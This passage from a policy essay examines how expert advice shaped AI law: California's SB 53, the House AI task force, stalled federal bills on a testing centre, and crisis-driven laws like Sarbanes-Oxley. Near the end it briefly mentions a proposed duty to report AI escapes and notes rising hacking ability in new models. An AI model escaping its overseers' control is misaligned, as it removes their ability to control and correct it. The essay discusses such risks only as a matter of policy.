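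For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), Caroline Kenny, David Rose and colleagues surveyed and interviewed British MPs, peers and parliamentary staff. They found that these groups used research to question the government, but also to support positions they already held. For *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London tracked the recommendations of seven House of Commons committees. Governments accepted about 40% of the recommendations overall, and about a third of those that asked for a significant change in policy.

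Acceptance doesn't prove influence, because a committee can recommend what ministers already intend to do. But the method suits AI well. The Commons committee that listed ten gaps in British AI law in November 2026 can expect a government reply early in 2027, and anyone will be able to check the reply against each gap.

### California: from a veto to SB 53

California provides the clearest case of an AI law that came after expert advice. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The same day, he announced that he would consult leading academics. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the resulting working group, which published a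 draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. Three weeks later, Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, and credited the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The timing suggests influence, but many of the ideas were older than the report.

| The working group's advice | Was it already in the vetoed 2024 bill? | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices and tests | Yes, in part | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report on each new model |
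| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Only for developers | Developers must report serious incidents, and the public has a way to do so |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Yes | Companies may not punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger |
| Outsiders should test models, with legal protection for researchers | Audits, but not the protection | Companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no audits and no protection |
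| Thresholds should change with the technology | Yes, through a state board | A state department suggests updates every year, and the legislature decides |

The whistleblower clause cannot have come from the working group's report, because Wiener had put it in SB 53 by the end of February, before the draft report appeared. The requirement for public reporting of incidents more likely came from the report, since the working group asked for it and the 2024 bill lacked it. The group had limited influence on outside testing. Wiener's July version of the bill included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

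The larger change was that SB 53 mostly makes developers disclose what they are doing, whereas SB 1047 would have made them responsible for preventing harm. The report argued for transparency, so it probably contributed to this change. But Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had rejected the stricter approach, and companies had lobbied hard against it. The report let both men change position without appearing to give in, which is a partly political use of expertise, but one that produced a law in a year.

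Parts of SB 53 later reached Congress in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, which has the same "frontier AI framework", revenue threshold and deadlines for reporting incidents. The working group had not proposed the revenue figure or the deadlines. The federal drafters seem to have found workable text in the state statute rather than in the expert report behind it.

### The House task force and the bills that followed

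The House of Representatives set up an AI task force in February 2024, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, with 12 members from each party. The task force heard from more than 100 experts and made 89 recommendations in its report that December. It asked Congress to support research into how to evaluate AI and to keep backing the development of technical standards. It also favoured leaving regulation to the agencies that already supervise each industry.

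Obernolte's 2026 bill to codify the centre at NIST fits this advice well, because it creates a source of technical help and leaves regulation to others. But the idea of codifying the centre predates the task force's report. Senators Cantwell and Young introduced their first bill to authorise the institute in April 2024, and Obernolte introduced one that September, three months before the report came out. He also co-chaired the task force, so the match between its recommendations and his bill may reflect views he already held.

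The task force's hearings may still have improved the details, but the public record does not connect particular witnesses to particular clauses. Congress could record such links with little effort by listing in committee reports the technical advice that members received and the parts of the bill it changed. Researchers would then not have to guess from dates.

Two of the three 2026 bills to codify the centre came from Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Lieu, who has a degree in computer science. They needed less help than almost anyone else in Congress. Their knowledge may explain why they took up a technical and unglamorous subject, but it has not been enough to get either bill enacted.

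### What stopped the bills

By the autumn of 2024, when large developers joined the call to write the centre into law, Congress had the information it needed to decide. Axios reported that Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, killed that year's bill because he saw it as a way for the Biden administration to over-regulate AI. By February 2025 Young was holding back a new version until the White House made its plans clear, and was willing to change the institute's name to satisfy anyone who objected.

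The 2026 attempt went smoothly in committee. The House Science Committee took up ten AI bills together, and *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the committee's Democrats, records that members added two Democratic amendments to Obernolte's bill by voice vote, without a formal count. Because Republicans led the committee, this suggests that the bill did not divide the parties. Yet by early December, more than five months later, neither the bill nor any of the proposals for mandatory testing or audits had become law.

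Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, and 2026 was an election year, so one stalled bill is weak evidence of whether members listened to advice. But a popular, cheap and voluntary measure that passed committee unanimously should have had a better chance than most.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the main problem is a lack of will. He told Transformer that Congress can make its support agencies as large and well funded as it likes, but does not seem to want to. Voters tend to assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians argue for hiring more. In Goldschmidt's 2023 survey of congressional staff, 80% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans strongly agreed that polarisation had caused otherwise uncontroversial ideas to fail in recent years. One House legislative director complained that political incentives were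 "increasingly divorced from policy".

Party also affects how members judge their access to information. In the same survey, taken under a Democratic president, 55% of Democratic staff but only 19% of Republican staff thought Congress had adequate procedures for getting information from the executive. If many members object to secrecy only when the other party holds the White House, a better reporting law will still lack consistent support.

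The AI measures that have advanced fit this explanation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, became law in May 2025. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such fakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*. Members could understand the harm without a technical briefing, and neither party wanted to defend the people responsible. Cruz, who had stopped the bill on the testing centre, was the lead sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so he was willing to legislate on AI when he agreed with the aim.

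The Brennan Center replies that lawmakers' will to act is hard to separate from what they know. It argues that lawmakers without neutral advice rely more on one-sided sources, some with ties to major donors, and so find it harder to agree even on basic facts. Cruz's position gives this argument some support. In 2025 his spokesman told Axios that the institute rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'", and evidence about what models can do bears directly on that claim. The Trump administration expanded testing in May 2026, after new models showed a jump in hacking ability. The evidence seems to have changed some minds, but only once it became alarming, two years after the institute began collecting it.

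Members don't need more technical knowledge to schedule a vote on Obernolte's bill, so priorities and party leadership probably account for most of the delay. Expert advice matters more for FRONTIER, because without it even members who want to pass the bill could write a standard that nobody can apply.

### When a crisis opens the way

The best argument for standing institutes is that a crisis can suddenly create the will to legislate, which advice rarely does, and that lawmakers then use whatever is ready. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy windows" for the short periods when a problem is urgent, a worked-out proposal already exists, and the politics allow action.

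The American law on company auditors shows how a scandal can produce the votes for a bill based on expert advice that lawmakers already have. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the Senate Banking Committee held ten hearings with former regulators, accountants and other specialists, and approved a bill on 18 June 2002. The bill's prospects were uncertain until the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted a week later that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. The Senate passed the bill by 97 votes to 0 on 15 July, and President Bush signed it into law as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. Much of the act's text, including the creation of a new board to oversee auditors, came from the committee's work before the WorldCom scandal.

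Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, compared several of the same law's rules on company governance with the research available at the time. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she found that most of the studies did not support those rules, and that members had hardly discussed the studies before voting. Congress was responding to a crisis and had very little time to check what it was enacting.

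Many AI proposals already exist, and the evidence is much stronger for some, such as a duty to report escapes, than for others, such as a biological threshold. An adviser could show how strong the evidence is for each clause before lawmakers have to vote in a hurry.

Speed would still be a problem. The Senate voted 20 days after WorldCom's admission. The congressional technology office that Representative Mark Takano proposed in October would have two weeks to answer a question, so it might have time for only one round of questions in a crisis that moved as fast.
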